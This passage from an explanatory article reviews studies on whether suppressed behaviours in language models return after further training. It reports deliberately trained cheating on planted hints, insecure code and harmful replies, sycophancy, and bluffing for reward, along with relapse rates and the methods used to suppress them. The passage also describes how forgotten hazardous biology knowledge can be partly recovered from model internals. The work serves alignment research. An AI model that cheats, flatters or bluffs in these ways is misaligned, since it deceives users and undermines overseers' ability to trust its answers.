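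A removed behaviour may also reappear because the test transfers it from the original model. Sharma and Trivedi demonstrated this with models trained to forget hazardous biology. They gave the original model a multiple-choice question with its answers reordered, then stitched its activity into a retrained model that had been given the question in the usual order. The retrained model tended to choose the letter that was correct in the reordered version. The answer had come from the original model, so its reappearance didn't prove that the retrained model had retained the knowledge.

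In a further test that didn't use the original model, the researchers calculated a pattern from the forgetful model and removed it from that model's activity. In one case, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 31 to 49 per cent, so some of the knowledge had survived. The original model scored about 65 per cent, and random guessing would score 25 per cent. This recovery still required access to the model's internal activity, so it doesn't show that a user could achieve the same with a prompt.

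The layer at which a behaviour reverts also doesn't show where the model stores it. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, combining fine-tuned early layers with original later ones, the hybrids built from Llama-2-7B and Tülu 3 never reached the fine-tuned model's rate of sycophancy. The change was evidently spread over more of the network than the forward test suggested.

### How much suppression survives more training?

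Later training is a more realistic way for a behaviour to return, because developers and customers often fine-tune a model again. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, using two deliberately misaligned models. One learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions only when there was a planted hint to follow, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named the answer. The other learned to write insecure code and also gave harmful replies to a wide range of unrelated questions.

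The researchers then tried to remove each behaviour. Their own method, PEARL, builds on GRPO. Once a model mostly behaves well, GRPO rarely samples a reply that starts badly, so the model gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL saves bad replies from the misaligned model, cuts them off at random points and makes the model continue from there. In the cheating task, the continuation earns 1 point if it reaches the right answer and loses 1 if it reaches the planted one.

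The study compared PEARL with ordinary GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and a supervised method that teaches the model to correct a bad opening. It also tested gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the bad examples less likely, but this left the cheating rate at 45 per cent. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B abandoned a right answer for the planted one. The rate was 26 per cent in the original model and 70 per cent after training taught it to cheat. A dash means the study gives no figure.

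| Method | Right after suppression | After 500 more cheating examples | After 2,000 more cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Supervised correction of bad openings | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last column shows relapse in the strict sense, because the test is the same and the later data had nothing to do with hints. Cheating roughly doubled with each of the three methods, but all three models still cheated much less than the original model had. Training on 2,000 further cheating examples brought back much more of it. But the same number had raised the rate from 26 to 70 per cent the first time, so these models seem to have relearned the behaviour more slowly than they first learned it. If the training settings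 were comparable, this is the opposite of rapid reacquisition. Bouton notes that reacquisition can be slow in animals too, especially after many extinction trials.

PEARL's advantage did not extend to the smaller Qwen3-4B, where it matched supervised fine-tuning after 500 cheating examples but held up less well after 2,000. He et al. suggest that targeted examples work well when developers know exactly what triggers the behaviour.

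PEARL had a clearer advantage with the broadly misaligned model, which had no such trigger. Before suppression, 29.5 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.8 per cent, but training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8 per cent. After GRPO, the same training raised it from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent, while after PEARL it stayed below 2 per cent. PEARL also did better than a version of GRPO with the same number of replies per prompt, so sampling more replies did not fully explain the difference. Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back after any of the methods tested.

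### How far do these results apply to sycophancy and overconfidence?

The model's cheating is more like sycophancy than its artificial origin suggests. Many of the hints were claims of authority, and the original model already gave in to a quarter of them, so the training strengthened an existing tendency. But researchers created most of the cheating with 2,000 examples in a single format, while sycophancy can develop over several stages of training and appears in many kinds of conversation. In rats, extinction in three settings reduced renewal less when the original learning had also taken place in three settings. Correcting sycophancy may likewise require training in more situations than correcting a model that cheats from planted hints.

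Later training may also favour the removed behaviour more than the training in these experiments did. The reasoning examples did not particularly reward following hints, but another round of preference training might reward agreement again, and another round of right-or-wrong grading would reward guessing. In the socialization model, good conduct fades for the same reason, as contrary experiences accumulate. The small relapses after unrelated data could therefore understate how much a corrected model would relapse during ordinary development.

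Tests of sycophancy show more about whether it returns with new prompts than whether it returns after later training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a correction that removes the parameters most involved in sycophancy. Sycophancy also fell on new questions, on an unfamiliar dataset, with different wording and with other ways of influencing the model. But the model became less likely to update on credible sources too, so some of the apparent improvement was a general resistance to information in the prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers used questions from three benchmarks to train models to answer as they would have without the user's suggestion, then tested sycophancy on a fourth benchmark.

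Other corrections are narrower. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that tuning selected parts of SmolLM, a small model, reduced sycophancy from 24 to 3 per cent under the usual prompt. Under a different prompt, sycophancy fell only from 27 to 19 per cent, which could be chance in a test of 100 questions. This is incomplete generalization, because the correction never worked well under the second prompt.

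A long conversation can expose the same weakness. If a corrected model keeps its answer after one objection but changes it after the tenth, the correction did not extend to contexts with that many objections. This is not a relapse in the strict sense, because the model's weights did not change during the conversation. Testing for relapse would mean repeating the same long conversations after further training.

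*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on another task can damage abstention, making models less honest about what they do not know. A repair that targeted particular neurons needed only about 128 examples to recover as much honesty as it could. The small number of examples suggests that the models had kept much of the underlying ability, but it doesn't show whether the repaired behaviour would survive further training.

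A correction can also last because it has become worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic problems in which it had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. When the statement did not follow, the model could bluff for a certain payment $b$ by saying that it did. It could instead answer honestly and support the answer with a list, which earned $r$ if a program accepted it. If the program accepts a share $p$ of the lists, honesty pays better on average when

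$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

The model began with $p=0.66$, and the researchers set the rewards so that this ratio was 0.92. The model's honesty then fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and it was no higher than 47 per cent after 160 steps. The researchers also trained another copy, at first rewarding it only for answers with valid support, which raised $p$ to 0.77. When they switched this copy to those less generous rewards, it stayed at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs. Its ratio was about 1.07, which means honesty now earned more reward, so its continued honesty need not be a habit left over from the earlier training.

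As a model becomes more skilled, it has less reason to abstain, because "I don't know" earns a fixed reward while the expected reward for answering rises. Mohamadi and colleagues restored abstention by penalising errors. Suppose a developer later improves such a model's medical knowledge. With a penalty of one, the model should abstain when it is 40 per cent sure of a dose and answer once it is 60 per cent sure. Fewer abstentions after further training would then be consistent with the reward. They would be evidence of relapse only if the model had also begun to answer questions on which it was still less than 50 per cent sure.
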